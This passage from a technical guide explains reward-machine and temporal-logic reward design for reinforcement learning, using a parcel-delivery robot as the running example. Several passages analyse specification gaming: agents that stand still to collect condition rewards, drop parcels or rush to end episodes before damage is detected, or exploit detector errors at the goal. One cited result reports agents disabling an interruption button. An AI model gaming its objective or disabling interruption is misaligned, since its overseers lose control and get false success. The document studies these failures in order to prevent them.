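The remedy is to conjoin the condition with the event at which the machine should evaluate it. The guard becomes `at_goal ∧ never_dropped`, or `∃(at_goal ∧ H ¬drop)` in PPLTL+. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* uses the same pattern for reaching a goal while maintaining a safety condition. If the door must also have opened, the formula is `∃(at_goal ∧ H ¬drop ∧ O door_opens)`.

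The door condition allows the opposite mistake. A transition to *failed* that requires only `¬door_was_opened` fires at step 1, because the robot has not opened the door by then. Also requiring `at_goal` delays the judgment until the robot arrives, but it makes the task stricter, because in the original machine a robot that arrives before opening the door can go back, open it and return.

A guard can safely stand alone if the condition's verdict is permanent once the guard is true. This holds for `drop` and `door_was_opened`, but not for `never_dropped` or `¬door_was_opened`. A simple test is to feed the machine the labels of a robot that stands still with its parcel. The machine should stay in its starting state and give no reward.

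### Penalizing a drop or withholding the reward

A machine can penalize a violation when it happens or withhold the reward at the end. Discounting weights these two responses differently. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 10 has a weight of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 at the start of the episode, while a reward of 1 at step 100 has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Suppose the parcel starts on a shelf. If the robot lifts the parcel, it will either drop it at step 10, with probability q, or deliver it at step 100. Leaving the parcel on the shelf is worth 0.

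| Response to a drop | Value of trying | Trying is better than doing nothing if |
|---|---|---|
| No delivery reward | 0.37(1 − q) | q is below 1 |
| No delivery reward and a penalty of 1 | 0.37(1 − q) − 0.90q | q is below about 0.29 |

With the penalty, a robot that has a 30% risk of dropping the parcel does best by never touching it, even though the penalty and the reward are both 1. This may be what the designer wants if a broken parcel is worse than an undelivered one. Withholding the reward treats the two outcomes as equal.

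If the machine uses a penalty instead of withholding the reward, the penalty can also be too small. Suppose a shortcut always causes one drop at step 10 but reaches the goal at step 50, while a careful route takes 100 steps. The shortcut is worth 0.61 − 0.90p, where p is the penalty, and the careful route is worth 0.37. The robot takes the careful route only if p is above about 0.26. As with the ledge and the ramp, withholding the reward after a drop removes the need to choose a penalty.

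*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty weight automatically. It assigns violations a cost, computed from the product state and the action and kept separate from the task reward. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the estimated total is above d and falls while it is below. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable level of violation instead of a penalty weight. Because the limit applies to the average, individual episodes can still exceed it.

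An early response can also make learning easier. If the machine only withholds the final reward, an agent that has never made a delivery gets 0 whether or not it drops the parcel. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) compared three rewards in small environments: the environment's own task reward, a single reward at the end of each episode that satisfies a temporal formula, and the same final reward with potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

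Shaping greatly improved learning. On a 9 × 9 grid where the agent had to visit colored cells in order without hitting walls or, at certain moments, bombs, neither the task reward nor the single final reward produced a successful policy in any of 28 training runs. Bacchiani extended these tests to one million episodes for the task reward and two million for the final reward. With shaping, all 28 runs succeeded within 3,000 episodes. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, none of 11 runs succeeded without shaping, and all 11 succeeded with it. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of early penalties, because shaping also rewards progress.

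Shaping can turn the lost delivery reward into an immediate penalty for the parcel robot too. If the potential Φ(u) is the best value v(u) obtainable from machine state u, then Φ is 1 in *ready* and 0 in *failed*, so dropping the parcel in *ready* adds 0.99 · 0 − 1 = −1 to the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use Φ(u) = −v(u), which adds 1 for the same drop. The optimal policies are the same with either sign, but with the negative sign, an agent that has not yet made a delivery may at first learn to drop the parcel.

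### Ending the episode or continuing after a failure

After a drop, the designer can end the episode or let it continue in *failed*. If *failed* gives no further rewards or penalties, the value from then on is 0 either way, so the choice doesn't change the best policy.

This changes if each step carries a penalty of 0.01 to encourage speed. Suppose the robot is 90 steps from the goal. Continuing incurs 0.595 in discounted step penalties and leads to a delivery worth 0.405, for a total of −0.19. If a drop ends the episode, dropping the parcel on purpose is better because it is worth 0. If the episode continues after a drop and the step penalties go on forever, a drop is worth −1, so delivery is better. The designer can also keep the early ending and add a penalty of more than 0.19 for the drop, although the necessary penalty depends on the distance to the goal.

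Ending the episode at the drop saves training time. If an untrained robot usually drops the parcel at step 10 of a 100-step episode, it gets ten times as many attempts from the same number of steps. Continuing the episode gives the robot practice in picking the parcel up, and with counterfactual updates, its steps after the drop also improve the estimates for *waiting* and *ready*.

If a time limit is part of the task, such as delivery by step 100, the best action can depend on the time left, so the policy needs the step number as an input, as in Bacchiani's experiments. If the limit only keeps training episodes short, the learning algorithm should not treat reaching it as a failure. The robot may have been one step from the goal, so the value estimate for that position should still include the reward for the likely delivery.

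### Satisfying a condition without testing it

An agent that never lifts the parcel satisfies "never dropped" without showing how well it carries parcels. Rewarding the condition itself can encourage this behavior. If the machine gives 0.02 for every step at which `never_dropped` is true, standing still forever earns a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while a delivery adds at most 1. If the delivery ends the episode, the agent does better by never delivering.

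Requiring a goal event as well as the condition rules out an agent that does nothing, but some clauses may still go untested. In one of Bacchiani's examples, based on the FrozenLake grid world, an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset cell sometime after any visit to an activation cell. One path visits both cells, while another avoids the activation cell, so the reset rule never applies. Both paths reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the formula, and the usual measures of success are the same for both.

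Bacchiani's audit tests whether a part of the formula mattered in a successful episode by replacing that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing "visit the reset cell" with "false" turns the reset rule into "never visit the activation cell". If the episode still satisfies the changed formula, the reset requirement played no role. The vacuity score is the share of successful episodes in which this happens:

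V = 1 − P(the part mattered | the episode satisfied the formula).

The environment may cause a high score, so the audit also computes the lowest V that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. It then subtracts the average V of other learned policies with similar success rates and task rewards from the policy's own V. The difference, called the excess, shows whether the policy leaves the clause untested more often than comparable policies do.

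The test is less useful for a bare prohibition. Replacing `drop` with "true" in "never drop the parcel" makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so the test counts the prohibition as having mattered in every successful episode, even one where the robot never touched the parcel. Bacchiani flags parts that every success requires and treats them only as sanity checks. A designer can get a more informative result by naming the trigger, as in "every lifted parcel reaches the goal". Replacing "reaches the goal" with "false" gives "never lift a parcel", which a robot that never touches a parcel still satisfies.

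Bacchiani sorts the results into six cases:

| Case | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies exercise a clause to different degrees, depending on the training reward | The reset rule in FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every training reward | In a taxi task, every policy avoided the warning that would have required a maintenance visit |
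| Attenuation | Policies differ, but the training reward does not explain why | In an office task, agents collected coffee and mail in different orders |
| Reward/satisfaction tradeoff | The task reward and the formula favor different policies | With the task reward, agents disabled an interruption button in 47 of 50 runs; with the formula-based rewards, none did |
| Learnability or stability split | Only some training rewards reliably lead to a satisfying policy | The grid with colored cells |
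| Specification-ablation hazard | Weakening a clause and retraining is not a valid test of its influence | Most clauses in published specifications |

The FrozenLake result comes from 50 training runs for each reward. With the single final reward, the average excess was 0.237 (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325), so these agents tended to leave the reset rule untested. With shaping, the average was −0.165, and with the task reward it was not clearly different from zero. The map allowed equally good policies that tested the rule, so the environment did not force agents to leave it untested. The result with the single final reward is the paper's only clear case of matched excess, but it persisted when Bacchiani changed the reward size, the learning algorithm and its settings.

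The taxi result is weaker evidence about the environment because it comes from five runs per reward, and uniform results from the learned policies are enough to meet the definition of invariance. The agents avoided the warning, but this alone does not show that they had to. For clauses that successful policies leave untested, Bacchiani recommends test scenarios that force the trigger. For the parcel, this could mean starting some episodes with it already in the robot's grip.

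The last case in the table instead concerns whether a clause influenced training at all. The obvious test is to weaken the clause, retrain the agent and compare the two policies. Without training any agents, Bacchiani checked whether this test would be valid for 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. The specifications contain 4,526 places where a part could be weakened. In 3,482 of them, weakening the part produces the same formula as a change elsewhere, so the test could not attribute a difference to one part. In 1,297 places, which can overlap with those 3,482, the part is required for every success. Only 631 places, or 14%, passed the initial screen.

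Even a change that passes may be uninformative. For example, one agent could train on "deliver without a drop" and another on "deliver". If some policy always delivers without a drop, it is optimal for both tasks. Bacchiani proves this for undiscounted rewards that depend only on whether the episode satisfies the formula. Both agents may then learn the same policy, and any difference between their policies may be due to chance. With discounting and a reward given on arrival, the two tasks can have different optimal policies, as with the shortcut that causes a drop.

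A valid experiment needs goals that no single policy can satisfy at once. Bacchiani trained one group of FrozenLake agents to visit the activation cell and another to avoid it, with 50 runs per group and the same task reward available to both. The agents learned their goal in every run. The difference between the cells the two groups visited was 0.618, well above the chance threshold of 0.026.

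## Aligning labels with actions whose effects come later

Even if the formula and automaton are correct, the reward can be wrong if a label arrives at the wrong step. If the detector reports an opening one step late, the automaton rewards the robot's next action instead. If the episode ends before the late report, the automaton gives no reward. The timing depends on what the labeling function receives and on which state's label the automaton reads after each action.

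### What the labeling function receives

In this example, step t takes the robot from state t to state t + 1. At step 3 the robot toggles the shut door, so the door is first open in state 4. At step 4 the robot walks on. The machine gives a reward of 0.1 for moving from *waiting* to *ready*.

| The labeling function receives | It can report | First true at | Action that earns the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
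| the state just left | "door is open" | step 4 | walking on |
| the state just reached | "door is open" | step 3 | toggling |
| the state just left and the action | "robot toggles a shut door" | step 3 | toggling, even if the door jams |
| the whole step (s, a, s′) | "door opens now" | step 3 | toggling, if the door opens |

If the machine reads the label of the state the robot just left, the reward goes to the action after the one that earned it. Q-learning can still find the right action, because every action in state 4 receives the 0.1, so toggling in state 3 is worth 0.1γ and remains the best choice. The delay is a bigger problem at the end of an episode. If the environment stops as soon as the robot reaches the goal, the machine never reads the goal's label, and the robot gets no reward for a perfect delivery.

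A label computed from the state and the action is fixed before the outcome is known. If the door jams on one toggle in five, the machine still moves to *ready* on those toggles. A robot that toggles once and then goes around the door therefore collects the full reward in every episode, although the door opened in only 80% of them. It has no reason to check the door and try again.

Labeling each pair of observation and action works when the event is the action itself, such as pressing a button. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses this method, and Roy and colleagues do the same for their machines with clocks. In one of their examples, a proposition means "moving into state s₁", but the state and action determine whether this happens only if the move is certain to succeed. In their Frozen Lake environment, actions succeed with probability 0.8, so a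 label based only on the observation and action cannot indicate at that step whether the agent has just slid into a hole.

A designer who is unsure which form a proposition needs can start with L(s, a, s′), which includes every input the other forms use, and leave unneeded inputs unused.

### The successor-label convention

Under the successor-label convention, the machine reads the label of the state just reached. For labels that depend only on a state, the two possible update rules are:

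- u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), which follows the convention
- u′ = δ(u, L(s)), which reads the state just left

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) and *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) use the first rule, while *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the second. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also use the second in their recent work on RM-VLM, where they estimate the machine's state at time t from the image at time t − 1. A designer who combines a machine from one paper with code from another can therefore be off by one time step without getting an error message.

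Bacchiani points out that the convention matters when outcomes are random. In a deterministic environment, the state and the action fix the next state, so a program could compute the next label in advance. In a random one, the label is unknown until the environment has drawn the next state. The product then has the transition probabilities

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

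For the door that jams one time in five, toggling in *waiting* has these results:

| Label computed from | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| the state just reached | door open, *ready* | door shut, *waiting* |
| the state just left and the action | door open, *ready* | door shut, *ready* |
| the state just left | door open, *waiting* | door shut, *waiting* |

Only a label computed from the state and the action puts the machine in a state that contradicts what happened. A label computed from the state just left is consistent with the random outcome, but it leaves the machine one step behind. A policy that receives the full environment state can make up for this because it observes the open door directly, but a policy that receives camera images has to learn to recognize the open door itself for that step, which duplicates the labeling function's work.

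### The label of the initial state

No action leads to the initial state, so L(s, a, s′) has no previous state or action to take as input there. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) use empty placeholders for both and write the initial label as L(∅, ∅, s). An episode then has one more label than actions. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, an agent fetches coffee and reaches the office in four moves. The trace has five labels, and the machine reads the first before the agent moves.

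Other definitions and programs skip this label. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) includes it in its definition of a trace, but its definition of a noisy trace starts with the first move. In *rm_environment.py*, part of the code that Toro Icarte and colleagues released, each step performs the action and then calls the detector, as the successor-label convention requires. But the reset function puts the machine in its starting state without calling the detector.

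Reading the initial label matters if the door is already open when the episode starts and "door is open" takes the machine to *ready*. A machine that reads this label is in *ready* before the first action. A machine that doesn't read it reaches *ready* at step 1 if the door is still open, but stays in *waiting* if the door swings shut during that step. Similarly, for a condition such as "the robot was never in the forbidden zone", a machine that skips the initial label misses a violation that exists only at the start.

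Events such as `door_opens` and `drop`, by contrast, should be false in the initial label because nothing has happened yet. If a detector falsely reports an opening when the door starts open, adding the initial label to the trace only moves that error from step 1 to the start of the episode.

The initial label also has no preceding action to reward. If that label alone completes the task, the designer has to exclude such starting positions or decide that the first action earns the reward.

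Two short episodes show which rules a program follows. In the first, the robot starts one step from the goal with the task otherwise complete, and the reward should arrive with that step. In the second, the condition is true only in the initial state, and the machine's state after the first step shows whether it read the initial label.

### When one proposition is a step late

If the robot pushes the door open and enters the goal area within the same step, `enter ∧ O door_opens` accepts the entry and `enter ∧ Y O door_opens` does not. The designer may have chosen the first formula deliberately, but a door sensor that reports one step late turns it into the second. The late sensor delivers `Y door_opens` in place of `door_opens`, and `O Y door_opens` is equivalent to `Y O door_opens`.

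| Late by one step | What the machine evaluates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `enter ∧ O door_opens` | accepts an opening before or during the entry |
| the door | `enter ∧ Y O door_opens` | rejects an opening during the entry |
| the entry | `Y enter ∧ O door_opens` | also accepts an opening one step after the entry |
| both | `Y(enter ∧ O door_opens)` | correct, but one step late |

A late `enter` does the most harm here, because a robot can go around the door, enter the goal area, open the door from the inside and collect the reward. If both propositions are late by the same amount, they stay in order, and the delay only adds one step of discounting and may lose the last label of the episode. So when a camera detects the door and a faster sensor reports the robot's position, the designer can delay the position signal to match the camera.

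### Damage that shows three steps later

Some effects take more than one step to appear. Suppose the parcel falls at step 5, the robot picks it up, and a camera first detects the damage at step 8. The task now has no penalty for a drop itself, but it has a penalty of 1 for damage that a drop caused. Damage from other causes, such as poor packing, is not penalized. The detector reports `drop` and a new event, `damage_seen`, which is true at the step when the damage first shows. The designer attributes damage to a drop if it shows at most k steps after the drop.

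Leaving out the door and the delivery, the automaton for k = 3 has a state *clear*, a state *failed* and three pending states, which record that a drop has occurred and its result is still unknown:

- In *clear*, a `drop` leads to *pending 3*, or directly to *failed* with the penalty if `damage_seen` is true at the same step. `damage_seen` without a `drop` changes nothing.
- In a pending state, `damage_seen` leads to *failed* and gives the penalty. Without `damage_seen`, another `drop` leads to *pending 3*.
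- Any other label lowers the number by one. From *pending 1*, it leads to *clear*.

The designer could instead put a countdown timer in the detector and have it report one finished event, `damage_by_drop`. The two versions process the episode as follows:

| Step | Event | Automaton state afterwards | Timer in the detector afterwards | Detector's report with the timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `drop` | *pending 3* | 3 | (empty) |
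| 6 | none | *pending 2* | 2 | (empty) |
| 7 | none | *pending 1* | 1 | (empty) |
| 8 | `damage_seen` | *failed* | 0 | `damage_by_drop` |

In general, the automaton needs k pending states, or k + 2 states in all. No two pending states can merge. For example, if one step passes without an event and damage shows at the next, the machine should give the penalty from *pending 3* but not from *pending 1*, and the same argument works for any other pair. Without a time limit, one pending state is enough, and if only a drop can damage the parcel, the reward needs no pending state, because `damage_seen` already implies a drop.

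As a past-time formula, the condition for k = 3 is

`damage_seen ∧ (drop ∨ Y drop ∨ Y Y drop ∨ Y Y Y drop)`.

The update rules store three bits, which have eight combinations. Four states, *Clear* and the three pending ones, hold the same information because only the latest drop matters.

The timer reduces the automaton to two states, *clear* and *failed*, but it does not reduce the total memory because the timer itself takes k + 1 values. As with a latch in the detector, the policy also has no access to the timer's value, so at step 7 the robot cannot tell that a recent drop makes an inspection worthwhile.

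A clock in the machine keeps the description short and the memory visible, but its values enlarge the product state space. In one taxi task by Roy and colleagues with whole-number clocks, 500 environment states and 6 machine states gave 51,000 product states, 17 times as many as without the clock values. The agent visited only 1,050 of them during training. With continuous time, the same task had about 1.4 million product states, and the agent visited 3,148. Roy and colleagues explain that many product states are unreachable, so the full product size can greatly overstate how much the agent has to learn.

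### Pending states that the reward does not need

A pending state can help the policy even when the reward is predictable without it. In the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A machine with one state predicts every reward, but it does not record whether a cookie is waiting. A better machine moves after the button press to a pending state that means "there is a cookie in one of the two rooms", and to another state once the agent knows which room the cookie is in. Both machines define the same reward, so comparing only rewards would not reveal the difference.

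Counterfactual updates become unreliable in such cases, as the same paper notes, because a step may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another. In the parcel example, a hidden crack makes damage likely in *pending 1* and impossible in *clear*, although the robot's observation is the same in both. Suppose damage shows at the next step from *pending 1* with probability 0.3, and the agent records nine steps from the same position in *clear* for every real step from *pending 1*. Counterfactual updates apply those nine harmless steps to *pending 1* as well, which lowers the estimated penalty from 0.3 to 0.03.

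*rm_environment.py* skips counterfactual updates for machine states that the previous label rules out, but this does not solve the problem, because an empty label rules out *pending 3* but leaves *pending 2*, *pending 1* and *clear* possible. It is safer to update only the actual machine state while damage may be hidden.

### Episodes that end before the effect appears

If the robot delivers the parcel at step 7 and the episode ends there, the camera can't detect the damage at step 8. This gives the agent a reason to hurry after a drop. Suppose a careless route always drops the parcel at step 5 and reaches the goal at step 7, and damage would show at step 8 in 30% of episodes. A careful route takes 10 steps without a drop. Delivery earns a reward of 1, detected damage incurs a penalty of 1, and γ is 0.99.

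If the machine gives the reward on arrival and ends the episode, the careless route is worth 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 and the careful route 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the agent learns to drop the parcel. If the machine delays the outcome until step 8 and rewards only an undamaged parcel, the careless route is worth 0.99⁸ × (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 0.37, so the careful route is better.

To wait, the automaton needs extra states for "delivered, result pending". It needs k − 1 of them if a drop and a delivery cannot happen at the same step, so two are enough for k = 3. The environment also has to keep running after the delivery while the result is pending.

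When the environment cannot continue, the designer must choose a reward for a pending result. Counting it as a success encourages the careless route, and counting it as a failure penalizes the 70% of drops that do no harm. The machine could also output the expected value, here 0.4, if the designer has a reliable estimate of the damage probability.

A designer who writes a future-time formula can make this decision without noticing. In the finite-trace logic that Bacchiani uses, X p ("p is true at the next step") is false at the last step, whatever p is. So a drop at the last step violates `G(drop → X ¬damage_seen)` but not `G(drop → ¬X damage_seen)`. For drops at earlier steps, the two formulas are equivalent.

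### Two causes with overlapping effects

Suppose the robot drops the parcel at steps 5 and 7, and damage shows at step 8. With k = 3, either drop could be the cause. If the machine only has to determine whether some recent drop explains the damage, one timer is enough, as long as it restarts at every drop. A timer that kept running from step 5 would expire after step 8, so if the drop at step 7 caused damage that showed at step 10, the machine would miss it.

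Assigning the damage to one drop is harder. The pattern of drops over the last k steps has up to 2^k combinations, and storing it still does not identify the cause, because the labels are the same whichever drop broke the parcel. The designer can give one penalty for the damage without choosing between the drops, or add a sensor that measures the force of each impact.

If the robot carries two parcels and the detector reports their events separately, the causes no longer mix, but each parcel needs its own timer. Together the timers have (k + 1)² combinations, which is 16 for k = 3 and 121 for k = 10.

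For some conditions, the timer should start at the earliest event instead of the latest. If the robot must return to the center within 30 steps of every visit to an outer region, several deadlines can be pending at once, but one return meets every deadline that has not expired. The earliest deadline is the strictest, so the timer should start at the first visit since the last return, and later visits should not restart it.

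### Clocks and deadlines from signal temporal logic

Bozkurt and colleagues handle overlapping deadlines for general signal temporal logic formulas by turning each formula into an automaton that has a clock and can split into copies. When an event starts a deadline, one copy continues with the rest of the formula and another starts with its clock at zero. The memory is a list of these copies and their clock values. RM-STL instead evaluates such formulas in the detector.

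In their worked example, the agent must eventually settle between positions 3 and 5, and whenever it leaves this region afterward, it must return within 1 time unit. The system treats positions near the boundary as uncertain. A position exactly on the boundary counts as inside with probability 0.5, and one that is 0.1 inside counts with probability 0.6. Each copy of the automaton carries a share of the total probability, and the reward is 0.1 times the share that is in accepting states. In the table, "main copy" is the copy that watches for further departures, and A and B are two deadlines:

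| Position | Time since the previous observation | Main copy | Deadline A | Deadline B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | | | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 open | | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 met, 0.1 open | 0.2 open | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 met, 0.1 missed | 0.2 met | 0.09 |

At the second observation, the agent counts as outside with probability 0.4. Half of this probability goes to deadline A, and the other half stays with the main copy. By the last observation, the clock for A has reached 1.2 and the clock for B only 0.3, so the agent comes back too late for A but in time for B. The missed 0.1 is permanently lost. The maximum expected return is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

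Their five test environments were CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and the robotic environments Reacher, Pusher, Fetch and Adroit. In each, the formula concerned only x, a scaled horizontal position such as that of the cart or a robot's fingertip or hand. The easier task was to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder task, the agent had to return within 30 steps to the center, defined as the region between −2 and 2.

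All agents used PPO and trained for 400,000 steps, with five runs per method and episodes of up to 500 steps. The comparison agents used either stored values of x or a recurrent network with 256 memory units. Every 5,000 steps, the experimenters tested each agent over 100 episodes.

The agents with the automaton generally did better than the comparison agents, especially on the harder task. The exception was Fetch, where the comparison agents were competitive on the easier task and the agents with the automaton did better on the harder task than on the easier one. This suggests that an extra requirement can sometimes guide learning. Bozkurt and colleagues presented these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

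They also tested a version with yes-or-no transitions instead of probabilities. Its success rates were about the same, but it usually satisfied the formula by a smaller margin, so the probabilities seem to help mainly with the margin. Both versions kept the list of deadlines and took their reward from the automaton, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the memory from that of the reward.

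In the harder task, every step in a target region can start another 30-step deadline, so the general method's list of deadlines can fill up. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest removing settled entries and merging similar clock values into intervals. For this requirement, a designer could replace the list with one timer that starts at the earliest visit since the last return. A general translation is more useful for formulas whose deadlines cannot be combined in this way.

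## How detector errors affect each encoding

Suppose a robot delivers its parcel in 100 steps without dropping it, but the detector falsely reports `drop` on 1% of steps. A single false report at any step is enough for the machine to treat "never dropped" as violated. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode without a false report is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the machine wrongly ends in *failed* in about 63% of episodes with no drop.

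### Small error rates in long episodes

One remedy is to count a drop only after two alarms in a row. A 100-step episode has 99 pairs of neighboring steps, each with a 0.0001 probability of two false alarms, so this rule counts a false drop in about 1% of clean episodes. However, `drop` is true only at the step of the fall, so even a perfect detector would never raise two alarms for one fall. The detector has to report a condition that lasts, such as "parcel is on the floor". If it recognizes a fallen parcel on 90% of steps, the rule catches 81% of falls where the parcel stays down for two steps, and none where the robot picks it up after one.

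The designer could also have a model judge a recording of the whole episode once, at the end. If that judgment is wrong 5% of the time, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Clean 100-step episodes counted as failures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 63% | gets worse as episodes get longer |
| Two alarms in a row | 1% | misses drops that are visible for one step |
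| One judgment of the whole episode | 5% | the policy gets no information about a drop before the end |

A detector that needs only one alarm would have to keep its false alarms to about 0.05% of steps to match the 5% error rate. With false alarms on 1% of steps, its error rate is below 5% only in episodes of up to five steps.

False alarms can also change which policy is best, because every extra step multiplies the chance of a reward by 0.99, as a discount factor would. Suppose a careful route takes 100 steps and never leads to a drop, while a shortcut takes 50 steps and leads to a drop 30% of the time. Even if the detector catches every real drop and there is no discounting, the careful route is worth 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 and the shortcut 0.7 × 0.99^50 ≈ 0.42, so the agent learns to take the shortcut.

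For "opened at some time", a false alarm credits the robot with opening the door when it has not. If the detector falsely reports `door_opens` on 1% of steps, a robot that never goes near the door still has a 63% chance of being in *ready* after 100 steps.

### Why both encodings make a false alarm permanent

A false alarm has the same effect whether the condition is encoded as a latch in the detector or as a *failed* state in the automaton. Once set, the latch keeps `never_dropped` false until the episode ends, just as the automaton stays in *failed*. Moving memory between the two preserves the reward on every trace, including traces with errors.

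The result differs only if the detector stores the recording instead of a bit and re-evaluates the recording at every step. A wrong output at step 30 then has no effect if the output is correct when the robot reaches the goal, because the guard `at_goal ∧ never_dropped` uses only the outputs given at the goal.

But this allows a new exploit. A robot that dropped its parcel can stand at the goal and wait for the detector to give a wrong answer. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the robot has a better than even chance of getting the reward within 14 steps. The designer can prevent this by ending the episode when the robot reaches the goal.

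### A belief over machine states

A system can also keep a belief, which is a probability for each machine state, and give this belief to the policy as an input instead of committing to one state.

Suppose the machine is certainly in *ready*. The robot drops the parcel on 0.2% of steps, and the detector reports 90% of drops and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. When an alarm comes, there are two explanations:

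- The parcel fell and the detector noticed: 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018.
- The parcel did not fall and the alarm is false: 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.00998.

The probability of *failed* is therefore 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998) ≈ 0.15. A policy that receives this probability can continue to the goal, whereas a machine that treats the label as correct would already be in *failed*.

If the following labels are empty, the belief stays near 0.15, because an empty label is about as likely after a drop as without one. Other evidence can correct it. Suppose a grip sensor reports "held" with probability 0.98 when the robot is holding the parcel and 0.05 when it is not, and a dropped parcel always stays on the floor for at least one step. If the sensor reports "held" one step after the alarm, the probability of a drop falls to

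0.15 × 0.05 / (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.98) ≈ 0.009.

To use this evidence, the machine needs separate states for "parcel on the floor" and "dropped but picked up again", since the grip sensor should give different readings in each. The reward does not require this distinction, so a minimal machine would combine them into one state.

A detector could store the same probability instead of its latch. The policy would then need that probability as an input, as it would need any latch.

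### Repeated errors with the same cause

The arithmetic so far assumes independent errors, but a shadow that looks like a fallen parcel can cause an alarm at every step while it is in view. If false alarms come in bursts of 20, a 1% false-alarm rate affects only about 5% of 100-step episodes. Requiring two alarms in a row then helps little, because nearly every false alarm has another next to it.

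Correlated errors can also make a belief inaccurate. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to finding gold at one cell. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to 1 − 0.7^k after k digs. The correct value stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or does not.

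Li and colleagues compared three ways to track the machine's state. During training, the agents received the true rewards but had only noisy information about the state.

- Naive tracking treats every predicted label as correct, so one error carries over into all later states.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state but treats the errors at different steps as unrelated.
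- Temporal dependency modelling uses a model that estimates the probabilities of the machine states directly from the history.

In the gold task, agents with naive tracking often mistook a nearby pyrite cell for gold, dug there, and went straight to the depot. Agents with independent updating repeatedly dug at the same cell. In a driving task, where the camera faces forward, agents with naive tracking often reversed through a red light because they could not see it and their tracking did not represent the uncertainty. In a cleaning task, agents with independent updating often stayed in the foyer while their belief that the kitchen was clean rose without evidence.

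With temporal dependency modelling, an agent learned about as well as one with perfect labels in all four environments, while an agent with a general-purpose memory and no reward machine made little progress. In effect, this method moves the history back into the detector, with its output now visible. However, the method needs labelled training data. Outside the gold task, the model learned from 2,000 episodes per environment with the true machine states marked, and a new machine would need a new model.

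### RM-VLM: separate images and a machine that remembers

RM-VLM, the system by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, tracks history in the automaton because of a bias described in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024). A model shown video frames in order tends to give steadily rising progress scores, regardless of how well the robot is doing. Shuffling the frames removes most of this bias, and the paper's method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), uses shuffled frames.

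However, shuffling also removes the order of events, which matters when a task has several stages. The RM-VLM paper tested this on 200 ideal episodes of "reach a triangle, then a circle". It measured how well the progress scores matched the true order of the steps, where 1 is a perfect match. GVL got 0.54. The result rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, so that each image showed what had already happened. It reached 0.99 when the labels determined where the first stage ended and GVL scored each stage separately.

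The language model that writes the reward machines first writes one set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment. The vision-language model then labels recorded episodes, and a small network learns to reproduce those labels, because querying the large model at every training step would take too much compute. The experiments used Gemma-4-31B as both the language model and the vision-language model.

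#### Prompts for lasting and momentary propositions

In the grid and robot environments, the labeling prompt covers one proposition, such as whether the drawer is open. It includes an image where the proposition is true and one where it is false, followed by numbered frames from the episode. The frames are in temporal order, but the model labels each one separately and describes the visual evidence before it answers.

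A pickup is momentary and does not show in a single image, so the model receives the whole episode and outputs the frame where an object disappears. The prompt includes a warning that an object may just be out of view. A program then moves the answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames. The small network trained on these labels compares two consecutive frames. It runs only when the agent uses the pickup action, so false alarms can occur at fewer steps.

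A separate prompt prepares the belief update. The language model classifies each proposition as lasting or momentary, then answers two questions about each lasting proposition in each machine state. The answers determine how likely the proposition is to be true there:

| True when the machine enters the state? | Can one action change it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 − ε |
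| no | yes | ε |
| no | no | 0 |

A momentary proposition always gets ε, a small number that the designer chooses. The model also lists which momentary propositions can be true together. The prompt used to write machines makes the same distinction between momentary events and lasting conditions. A machine needs a transition back if a lasting condition can become false again, but never for a momentary event.

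#### The belief update

Let L be the true label and L̃ the label that the detector reports. The new belief in machine state u′ is proportional to

Σ over u of belief(u) · Σ over L of P(L | u) · [δ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L).

The bracket is 1 if label L takes the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. P(L | u) comes from the prompt above. P(L̃ | L) comes from the detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms, and the designer still needs a small number of episodes with true labels to estimate them.

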